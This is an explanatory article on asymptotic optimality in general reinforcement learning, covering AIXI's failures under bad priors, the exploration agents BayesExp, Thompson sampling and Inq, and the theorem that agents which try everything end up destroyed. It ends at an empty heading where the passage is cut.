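# Tor Lattimore's asymptotic optimality results and their use in AI safety debates

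## What it means for a learning agent to become optimal in the long run

Asymptotic optimality is a standard for agents that learn by acting. An agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings has to make mistakes, so the standard requires only that its mistakes die away as it gains experience. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two exact versions of this standard and shows how far any agent can satisfy them when the world might follow any computable rule. The theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards. Its agents are idealised, and no computer could run most of them.

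Tor Lattimore is a research scientist at DeepMind in London. After many years of work on bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs), Lattimore now works on provenance in the SynthID project. The 2011 paper dates from Lattimore's time at the Australian National University, where Marcus Hutter supervised the doctorate. Hutter, Jan Leike, Michael Cohen and others brought the results into work on AI safety.

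### Agent, environment and value

At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is any computable rule, possibly involving chance, that produces the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or probabilities for it, after any history. Learning is therefore part of the policy, because one fixed rule can prescribe a lot of experimentation after ten steps and settled behavior after a million.

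This class of environments is enormous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of an environment that gives a reward of 1 only when the agent correctly labels the number of the current step "prime" or "composite". Most theorems in reinforcement learning concern much simpler environments, with a finite number of states that the agent can revisit. Lattimore and Hutter assume little beyond computability, partly because the class then includes the real world if physics is computable. For simplicity, their theorems cover only the deterministic environments in the class.

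Since the interaction never ends, the agent needs a way to weigh near rewards against distant ones. A discount function assigns a weight γ<sub>k</sub> to the reward at step k, and the weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy π in an environment μ, after the history h<sub>&lt;t</sub>, is the expected discounted reward from step t onwards:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

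Dividing by Γ<sub>t</sub> keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without that step all values would shrink to zero over time, and every policy would look optimal in the limit.

The usual choice is geometric discounting, where each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. With a fraction of 0.9, the next reward makes up a tenth of the total weight, and after 44 steps less than one per cent remains. An agent's effective horizon is how far ahead it must look before the remaining weight is negligible. This horizon is constant under geometric discounting. Under other discount functions it grows over time, and the rate of growth matters a good deal.

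### The strong and the weak standard

Write V* for the highest value that any policy could reach from a given history. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] = 0 .$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same gap vanishes on average:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] = 0 .$$

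Where chance plays a part, the limit has to hold with probability 1.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example of the difference. One lever always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever only at steps that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16...). That makes 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, and the average gap shrinks towards zero. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at every bad pull, so the gap itself never converges to zero. The agent therefore meets the weak standard in this environment but fails the strong one.

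Both terms of the gap use the same history, so both standards compare the agent with the best it can still do, not with what it could have achieved by acting differently earlier. Even an agent stuck in an inescapable "hell", as Lattimore and Hutter put it, therefore counts as optimal there.

### AIXI and the "good enough effect"

Hutter proposed AIXI as a candidate for an agent that does well everywhere. It starts from a universal prior, a starting belief that gives every computable environment a positive probability, with more for environments that a short program can generate. It revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. It always takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs, which makes it Bayes-optimal. AIXI is incomputable, so it serves only as a theoretical model.

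AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be worth the reward it gives up. Hutter conjectured that this much exploration would suffice for weak asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010. More generally, no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior is even weakly asymptotically optimal in this class of environments.

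Leike (2016) gives a compact proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, using an environment with two actions. Staying put gives a reward of 1/2 every time. Exploring sends the agent down a corridor without rewards, which is so long that entering it at step t is worth at most 1/t. If a Bayes-optimal agent enters the corridor infinitely often, then on late visits it must expect almost no reward from its policy, because a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value.

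The agent never stops giving the true environment some weight, because that environment predicts every observation correctly, and staying put there is worth 1/2. If the prior gave the true environment a probability of one in a thousand, the agent's best option would always look worth at least 0.0005. Once exploring the corridor looks worth less than that, a Bayes-optimal agent cannot choose it, so at some point it stops exploring for good. If the environment changes after that point so that exploring would bring the full reward of 1, the agent never observes the change and keeps collecting 1/2, which is half a unit below the best value. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

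The trouble comes from the breadth of the class. In ergodic environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always get back to any state, Hutter had shown that a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided its effective horizon keeps growing. (With a bounded horizon, a badly chosen prior can defeat it even there.)

### What deterministic agents cannot do

Orseau's result did not rule out agents that are not Bayes-optimal, but Theorem 8 of the 2011 paper rules out many of them. The theorem concerns deterministic policies, which specify exactly one action for each history, and the class of all deterministic computable environments.

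If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. The proof needs only two actions, "up" and "down".

In the first world, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best policy is to play up forever, which has a value of 0.5. Suppose some policy is strongly optimal. Whenever it is about to play down three times in a row, its value is at most 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36, which is about 0.14 below the best. If that happened infinitely often, the gap would not tend to zero, as strong optimality requires. So after some step T, the agent never again plays down three times in a row.

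The second world is the same as the first until T. After T, up still pays 1/2 and down still pays 0, but three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1: the third down pays 1, and so does every down from then on. An agent that never plays three downs in a row sees the same rewards in both worlds, and being deterministic it acts identically in both. It gets at most 0.5. Playing down forever would bring 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which is worth

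$$0.1 \times (0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + \cdots) = 0.9^2 = 0.81 .$$

The gap never falls below 0.31, so the policy is not strongly optimal in the second world. For other discount functions, a different number of downs opens the lock, and Lattimore and Hutter's general bound on the gap is 1/4. The second world must compute the number of downs, so the proof requires a computable discount function. The policy need not be computable, because the second world depends on it only through the single number T.

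No computable policy is weakly optimal. If a program can compute the policy, an environment can run that program to find the agent's next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. At every step, the best achievable value in this environment is 1 and the agent's value is 0. The practical importance of this result is debatable. The hostile environment is about as complex as the policy, and Lattimore and Hutter do not think the world is generally adversarial in this way. They do see a difficulty when the environment is itself a learning agent, because the two could then enter an endless arms race in complexity.

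For some discount functions, no weakly optimal policy exists. An example is γ<sub>k</sub> = 1/(k(k+1)), for which Γ<sub>t</sub> = 1/t. At step t, an agent with this discount function gives half its weight to rewards from step 2t onwards, so its horizon grows in proportion to its age. At step 1,000 the halfway point is step 2,000, and at step one million it is step two million.

Suppose the action up gives a reward of 1/2, down gives 1/4, and a lock opens only if the agent plays down from some step t all the way to 2t. In a world without the lock, each such run of downs takes up half of the agent's life so far and lowers the average value over that life by at least 1/64, however late it comes. A weakly optimal agent can therefore make only finitely many of these runs. If the lock is added to the world after the last one, playing down forever is worth at least 5/8, but the agent gets at most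 1/2, so the average gap never vanishes. Weak optimality fails here because the agent cares about a future so distant that testing its guesses about it takes a fixed share of its life.

### Exploring in bursts

For geometric discounting, Theorem 11 of the same paper describes a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in all deterministic computable environments.

The policy uses a fixed ordering of all those environments. Most of the time, it acts optimally for the first one that agrees with the whole history so far. At each step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of exploration, during which it picks actions by coin flips for about log n steps. The bursts get longer and rarer. With natural logarithms, a burst that starts around step one million lasts about 14 steps, and the agent spends about a hundred of its first million steps exploring.

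Whenever an observation contradicts the current model, the agent moves down the list. It never moves past the true environment, because no observation contradicts it, so it settles on one model after finitely many changes. That model may be false. Suppose that acting on it is noticeably worse than acting optimally on more than a vanishing share of steps. Then, with probability 1, infinitely many bursts begin at such steps. The effective horizon is fixed while the bursts keep growing, so the later ones all cover it. In each of these, the coin flips have the same small but positive chance of selecting the truly optimal actions over the whole horizon, so eventually they do. The agent would then observe something its model did not predict and drop that model, which contradicts its having settled on it. Since the time lost to exploring also becomes negligible, this proves that the agent's behaviour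 is optimal on average, whether or not its final model is true.

Single random actions would not be enough, since a lock that opens only after several "down" actions in a row might never open. By Theorem 8, no ordinary program can run the policy, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. A machine with a source of random numbers could run it for smaller classes that a program can list, such as Lattimore and Hutter's example of finite-state worlds with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

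### BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq

Coin flips are a crude way to explore, and the 2011 theorem does not cover environments that involve chance. Later agents return to Bayesian beliefs and add a reason to explore.

Lattimore and Hutter introduced BayesExp, an agent that behaves like a Bayes-optimal agent until it expects to learn enough from exploring. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the rule it uses to decide when to explore. If the expected information gain, meaning the expected change in the agent's beliefs, exceeds a threshold that falls over time, the agent spends one effective horizon following the policy it expects to learn the most from. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so these periods of exploration become rare. BayesExp is then weakly asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments,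 as long as its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again, with no separate exploration phase. If the rewards are lower than the drawn environment predicted, that environment becomes less probable. The true environment always keeps some probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's performance and optimal performance tends to zero, whatever the discount function, a property they call optimality in mean. This property neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it. They left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although some later papers describe it that way.

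They showed that it is not strongly optimal. In their counterexample, the agent keeps drawing environments in which two steps along an unrewarded path lead to a prize. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it follows its plan for a whole horizon and so takes the second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses at least 0.045 each time it does this, and it does this infinitely often.

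*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, the "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", which is designed to explore without committing to long expeditions. For every length m, Inq considers the most informative expedition of m steps. At each step, it takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)). It therefore has to choose a ten-step expedition ten separate times to complete it. If it committed to long expeditions in advance, its value would drop sharply again and again. As the information runs out, the probability of exploring falls to zero, and Inq's value converges with probability 1 to the best available in every computable environment, whether deterministic or stochastic.

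The proof requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can do as well. They also tested an approximation of Inq in simulated grids with a single hidden source of reward. On a 10-by-10 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20-by-20 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson agent often sampled environments where the reward was too far away to plan for and then moved at random.

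### Why Inq does not contradict the 2011 theorem

By Theorem 8, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal under computable discounting, which includes geometric discounting. Inq is strongly optimal under geometric discounting, but it randomises, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Leike stresses the restriction to deterministic policies in the 2016 thesis, and the Thompson sampling paper of the same year lists the case of randomising policies as an open question. Cohen and colleagues answer it and explain that randomising helps because a policy can then explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring goes to zero.

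The up/down example shows where the old proof fails. Suppose an agent that believes it is in the first world plays down at step t with probability 1/∛t. As t grows, the agent becomes very unlikely to play down in the near future, so its value approaches 0.5 and the gap tends to zero. But the chance of three downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t, and those chances add up to infinity, so the agent will keep playing three downs in a row. The old proof needs a step T after which this never happens in order to construct the second world, and no such T exists.

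Inq's more elaborate schedule does the same for locks of every length. Cohen and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that a fixed schedule of random actions would not be enough, since important features of an environment can appear so rarely that an agent whose exploration fades over time misses them. According to the Inq paper, a simple change to the 2011 argument shows that no computable policy, random or not, is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

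### An agent without a model of the world

All the agents so far keep explicit hypotheses about their environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present an agent called AIQI that does not. For each action it could take now, AIQI predicts its own future return, the discounted sum of rewards. It picks the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. It never simulates the world or plans ahead. As its predictions improve, choosing the action that looks best at every step produces a nearly optimal policy.

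AIQI never stops exploring, so it cannot close the gap completely. It meets a relaxed version of the strong standard. For any tolerance ε, its designer can choose settings that, with probability 1, keep the gap from exceeding ε in the long run. The proof depends on a "grain of truth" condition, which requires the predictors that AIQI considers to include the correct one for its own returns. This requirement is circular, because those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy it with reflective oracles, a theoretical device that lets agents reason consistently about systems that include themselves.

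Their theorem also gives a sense of how long the long run can be. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, it allows at most one random choice in a thousand steps. An AIQI agent that had settled on up in the up/down world would then choose down three times in a row by chance about once in eight billion steps.

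## How a badly chosen prior can stop an ideal agent from learning

Orseau's result holds for every universal prior, so AIXI stops exploring too early in some environments whichever one it starts with. But how much it explores before then depends on the prior. A universal prior gives more weight to environments that a short program can generate. The length of that program depends on the programming language, and the definition of a universal prior leaves the choice of language open. In the theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, including an interpreter for any other such machine.

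### Why a predictor can use almost any language

AIXI extends a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Solomonoff's predictor gives every program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, then forecasts the next symbol of a sequence by pooling the predictions of the programs that agree with the sequence so far. If a new programming language needs 20 extra bits to run programs written in the old one, switching to it reduces the weight of any hypothesis by at most a factor of 2<sup>20</sup>.

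*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) bounds how much the change of language can worsen predictions, measured by log loss, which penalises a forecaster more heavily the less probability it gave to what happened. However long the sequence, the predictor's total loss is at most 20 bits more than with the old language. For a sequence that some program generates without randomness, the change also adds at most a constant to the bound on wrong predictions.

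Young notes that a poor enough choice of machine can make that constant arbitrarily large. But it is still finite, and the predictor incurs it only once. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field have therefore treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for every choice of machine.

A predictor recovers from a bad prior because it sees the next symbol whatever it forecast, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but it may never find out what rewards a different policy would have produced. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this difference to show that no comparable guarantee of recovery can hold for AIXI.

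### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts with any computable policy P, however foolish, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, which is the average of all the environments weighted by an ordinary universal prior. Leike and Hutter then define a punishing world ν. As long as the agent does what P prescribes, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first deviation from P, it pays 0 forever. The new mixture combines the two:

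$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The weights sum to less than one, which the theory permits, and only their ratio matters. The result is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps a positive share of the weight it had in ξ.

While the agent follows P, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. After a million steps, the agent believes in the punishing world exactly as strongly as it did at the start. One positive reward after deviating from P would refute ν, but the agent would have to deviate to get it.

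With ε = 0.01, the agent puts about 99 per cent of its belief in ν and 1 per cent in ξ. If it deviates, it expects nothing in the first case and at most the maximum value of 1 in the second, so deviating is worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} = \frac{0.01}{1.01} \approx 0.0099 .$$

Following P has the value that ξ predicts for it, because the two worlds behave identically while the agent follows P. The agent therefore stays with P as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. If P yields 0.02 and another action would yield 1, the agent keeps following P.

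This bias adds about 7 bits to program length, because 7 extra bits are enough to run the ordinary language on the rigged one. It would add at most about 7 bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can make the agent lose nearly all the available reward at every step, forever.

Leike and Hutter apply this to some simple tasks. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI on any lever with a positive expected payoff. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, P might be a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then gets a third of the bits right too, while coin flips would get half. (If the agent cares only about the next reward, no threat about the future can deter it, and AIXI does succeed at prediction.)

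If ε is small enough, the agent follows P for any chosen number of early steps, whatever happens. Discounting makes the later steps negligible when seen from the start. So for every computable policy, some version of AIXI has almost the same starting value as that policy in every environment.

A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to agents that care only about a fixed number of steps m. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, the rigged machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's action at each step where the mask has a 1. Since all masks are equally likely, the underlying environment effectively receives random actions whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

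### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of machine intelligence in 2007. A policy's score is its expected value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu} V^{\pi}_{\nu} .$$

The sum runs over all environments ν, w<sub>ν</sub> is the prior weight of each, and the value is the one before any history. If AIXI and the measure use the same prior, AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition.

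If AIXI and the intelligence measure use different priors, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Some computable policy always scores that low, because it can store the worst possible actions for, say, the first thousand steps, and discounting makes later rewards count for little. A dogmatic prior built around that policy makes AIXI behave the same way. Changing only the measure's prior can also make AIXI score badly. If the measure puts 99 per cent of its weight on a world in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and a policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, comes as close as one likes to the top score under some universal prior.

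Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property. If another policy does better than a policy P in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as P does, and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than P in that environment, so it does not do at least as well as P in every environment.

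They compared AIXI's remaining claims with the other criteria on offer:

| Criterion | What it requires | Leike and Hutter's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest value in the actual environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
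| Maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence | The highest expected value under a universal prior | Depends on the choice of machine |
| Self-optimisation | Convergence to the best value throughout a class where some policy can achieve this | The class of all computable environments is too broad |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best value tends to zero | Impossible, by the 2011 theorem |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The gap tends to zero on average | BayesExp meets it, AIXI does not |

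Weak asymptotic optimality was the only remaining criterion that some policies meet and others fail regardless of the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter doubted that it was a good criterion, partly because it requires excessive and dangerous exploration. Their verdict on strong asymptotic optimality was too sweeping, since a later agent, Inq, is a counterexample.

### Are such priors too contrived to matter?

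Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their examples should count as unnatural. They prove that bad universal priors exist, which refutes any guarantee that AIXI learns well from every universal prior, but they do not prove that a typical prior is bad. Excluding the bad priors would require a definition of a natural machine, which no one has managed to give.

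In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a stable set of weights for the machines from the lengths of the programs they need to simulate one another, but found that none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine with a short program and that the standard machine can also simulate with a short program. This test would rule out the indifference prior, which needs an extra thousand bits for an agent with a lifetime of a thousand steps. It is much weaker against the dogmatic prior, because seven bits are enough in one direction and the other takes little more than a description of the ordinary machine, of P and of ε, which is short if P is simple. Someone would also still have to choose the standard machine.

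Averaging over all the machines still requires choosing their weights. Young proved that any weighted mixture of all Solomonoff priors is itself a Solomonoff prior for some machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

A Bayesian agent can also stop learning under a prior that nobody designed to cause this. Cohen and colleagues give an example in their 2020 paper with two actions, 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

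Suppose the agent tries action 1 once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 it gets the full reward forever. Otherwise it loses one payment and goes back to action 0, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875 ,$$

which is more than the 0.5 it would get by never trying. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore does explore in this example.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every i up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103, or about 99 per cent. Even if another try were certain to succeed in all the remaining cases, it would be worth at most

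$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455 ,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent goes back to action 0, which tells it nothing about action 1, so its beliefs stay as they are and it never tries again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 200, the agent misses half the available reward from then on. No threat of punishment is involved here. The agent gives up a sure payment each time it explores, and after one failure the chance of success is too small to justify that.

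Hutter's guarantee for finite ergodic environments and growing horizons still holds. An environment where one mistake lowers reward forever is not ergodic, so a prior over this class gives it no weight. As the horizon grows, a detour of fixed length takes up a smaller share of the future the agent considers.

### Agents that learn to play against each other

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, encountered the same problem in game theory. A Bayesian player's prior over how the others will play contains a "grain of truth" if it gives their actual policies a positive probability. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayes-optimal players with a grain of truth end up close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games, where no player can gain by changing its policy alone. It is hard to find a large class of policies that also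 contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, built such a class with reflective oracles, which AIQI also uses. The oracles answer queries about what a program will probably do, even if the program itself queries them. A program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to give, then give the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so each output has a probability of 1/2. Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein were both at MIRI.

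A grain of truth is not enough to guarantee that players who do not know what game they are in will reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose a dogmatic prior commits the first player to repeating heads, heads, tails, and another commits the second to heads every time. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one in three. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But both are doing well above the level at which a dogmatic agent abandons its prescribed sequence, so neither changes and they never reach an equilibrium.

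Thompson samplers converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. For any tolerance, the probability that each player's policy is within that tolerance of the best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable game with any number of players, even if they start out unaware that the others exist. The proof requires only optimality in mean, which earlier work had established for Thompson sampling. The players may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

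In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, revise these results. They write that the earlier paper did not correctly state or prove a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a repeated game with known rules, where everyone sees every move, Bayes-optimal players do come to play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium, without added exploration. They also drop the earlier claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian.

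Knowing the rules of the game makes a large difference, because a player can then work out what its rejected action would have earned against the move it has just seen. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. For unknown games, the revision still relies on Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues say the main obstacle for Bayesian players is the belief that exploration is too dangerous. Both results assume that all players use the same reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real agents.

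### How recent papers state AIXI's optimality

Some descriptions of AIXI still do not reflect the 2015 results. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) introduces the classical agent as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising" in Hutter's original sense. Every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent, and AIXI is self-optimising only in narrower classes of environments than the one it was designed for. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that model themselves as part of the world. It guarantees that a Bayesian agent's forecasts converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, which contains both the agent and its environment. As the dogmatic prior shows, an agent can accurately forecast what it will see and still act suboptimally.

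The most exact statement of AIXI's optimality is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose co-authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This is correct, but Leike and Hutter had shown that this kind of optimality depends on the choice of machine. Genewein and colleagues mention that people often consider the choice irrelevant, because one machine can simulate another with a fixed increase in program length, but they allow that it may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This would help an agent with a dogmatic prior only if the data showed what happens when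 someone departs from the agent's policy.

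## Why an agent that tries everything ends in a trap

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq fix under-exploration by making the agent explore more. But an agent that explores can also enter a trap, a part of the environment that it can never leave. Neither version of asymptotic optimality counts that as a failure.

Both forms of asymptotic optimality compare the agent only with the best it can do from its current situation, so an agent stuck in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter thought this was probably unavoidable for any learning algorithm in a non-ergodic environment, where some mistakes are permanent.

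Leike and Hutter added in 2015 that an agent can even meet the weak standard by heading for a trap, because the best policy inside a trap is often trivial. They also objected that BayesExp, which ignores reward when it explores, has to take some actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### An early dispute about exploration

Leike and Hutter's paper prompted an online discussion in August 2015. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought an AIXI-like agent that balances exploration and exploitation might be what was needed. If such an agent survived, it would learn the right model of the world whichever programming language its prior was based on.

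Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, replied that an agent that tries everything could survive only in a world where none of its actions could kill it. To converge under every prior, the agent has to try every course of action, including those that will probably destroy it or something much larger. Dai preferred an agent that simply maximises expected utility, using a better prior than a universal one.

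Armstrong agreed that the thorough explorer would almost certainly kill itself, and hoped to find the minimum amount of exploration an agent needs. Dai doubted that any such minimum could be independent of the prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence, and an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the dangerous theory is, and a fixed exploration rate doesn't change with that probability.

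Another participant suggested a learning phase, in which the operators override the agent's controls and make it try things until it loses its bad beliefs. Dai asked how the operators would know when to stop. A prior might give a lot of weight to a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and training can't rule out that world unless someone actually does it.

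Dai's alternative still requires someone to specify the better prior, and Dai did not have a formula for it. In an earlier essay, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers several accounts of what a prior represents. For example, it might measure how real each possible world is, but then it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real. Or it might measure how much a person cares about each world.

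### The theorem and its premises

Cohen and colleagues later proved a precise version of Dai's objection. Their main theorem has two premises. The agent must be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. The true environment must also satisfy the "No Heaven" assumption, which says that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 in the long run:

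$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Therefore, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event here is a set of possible infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent gets destroyed.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. For readers who doubt that a formal definition exists, they suggest using the set of histories in which the reader would judge, with a probability above 90 per cent, that the agent had been destroyed. A fixed definition could give the wrong answer. If an agent had arranged for a copy of itself to keep running elsewhere, for instance, some people would say it had survived the loss of the original machine.

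An event remains accessible if a computable plan of some fixed length always has at least some fixed probability ε of causing it when followed from a particular situation. That situation must keep recurring, and a program must be able to recognise it. If no such plan and situation exist, the event has become inaccessible.

### Why the agent has to try everything

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly. The child thought this very unlikely and never tested it, but was bothered that they might always be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent has to test even possibilities it considers very unlikely.

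Suppose the agent keeps finding itself on a high ledge. It has jumped twice and survived, and it never jumps again. A second world could be identical to the real one until the third jump, after which every reward is 1. This world is computable, because a program only has to follow the real world's rules and count the jumps. It also fits everything the agent will ever observe, because the agent never jumps a third time.

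Suppose the agent's value in the real world eventually stays below 0.9. It has the same experiences in the second world, so its value there stays below 0.9 too. But whenever it stands on the ledge in the second world, it could jump and get a value of 1. A gap of at least 0.1 therefore recurs forever, so the agent is not strongly optimal there, which contradicts the premise that it is strongly optimal in every computable environment. The same reasoning rules out stopping after any other number of jumps, including none, and shows that an agent that randomises has zero probability of stopping for good.

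The proof needs an extra argument for longer plans. With a discount factor of 0.9, a heaven that starts at the fiftieth step of a plan is worth only about 0.006 at the outset, too little to force the agent to begin. Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the plan one step at a time. The argument above shows that the agent takes the first step infinitely often. It is then infinitely often in a position where the second step might bring heaven at once, so it also takes the first two steps in a row infinitely often, and so on up to fifty.

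The "Try Everything" lemma applies to any computable deterministic policy, any recognisable situation that occurs infinitely often and any number of steps. With probability 1, the agent will infinitely often follow that policy from that situation for that many steps.

The theorem follows quickly. If destruction remains accessible, some plan causes it with a probability of at least ε each time, and the lemma says that the agent will keep carrying out that plan. Its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most

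$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts, about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500, and zero chance of surviving infinitely many.

Learning about the danger does not save the agent. After 400 attempts, it may have an excellent estimate of the risk and have seen no benefit, but the evidence is still consistent with a world in which attempt 401 leads to heaven. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to succeed in every environment in the class, including that one, however improbable it is.

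### The version for weak optimality

A weakly optimal agent can pass up some opportunities forever, provided they are rare enough. If it reaches the ledge only at steps that are powers of two, it can refuse to jump every time and its average shortfall from the optimal value will still tend to zero, even in a world where jumping leads to heaven.

Under the weaker theorem for weak optimality, every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that the situations where the agent could cause it no longer make up a positive share of all steps in the long run. An agent that stands on the ledge once in every thousand steps will still keep jumping. A weakly optimal agent therefore doesn't need to test rare dangers, but it must still test those it faces regularly.

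### What "incapacitated" means

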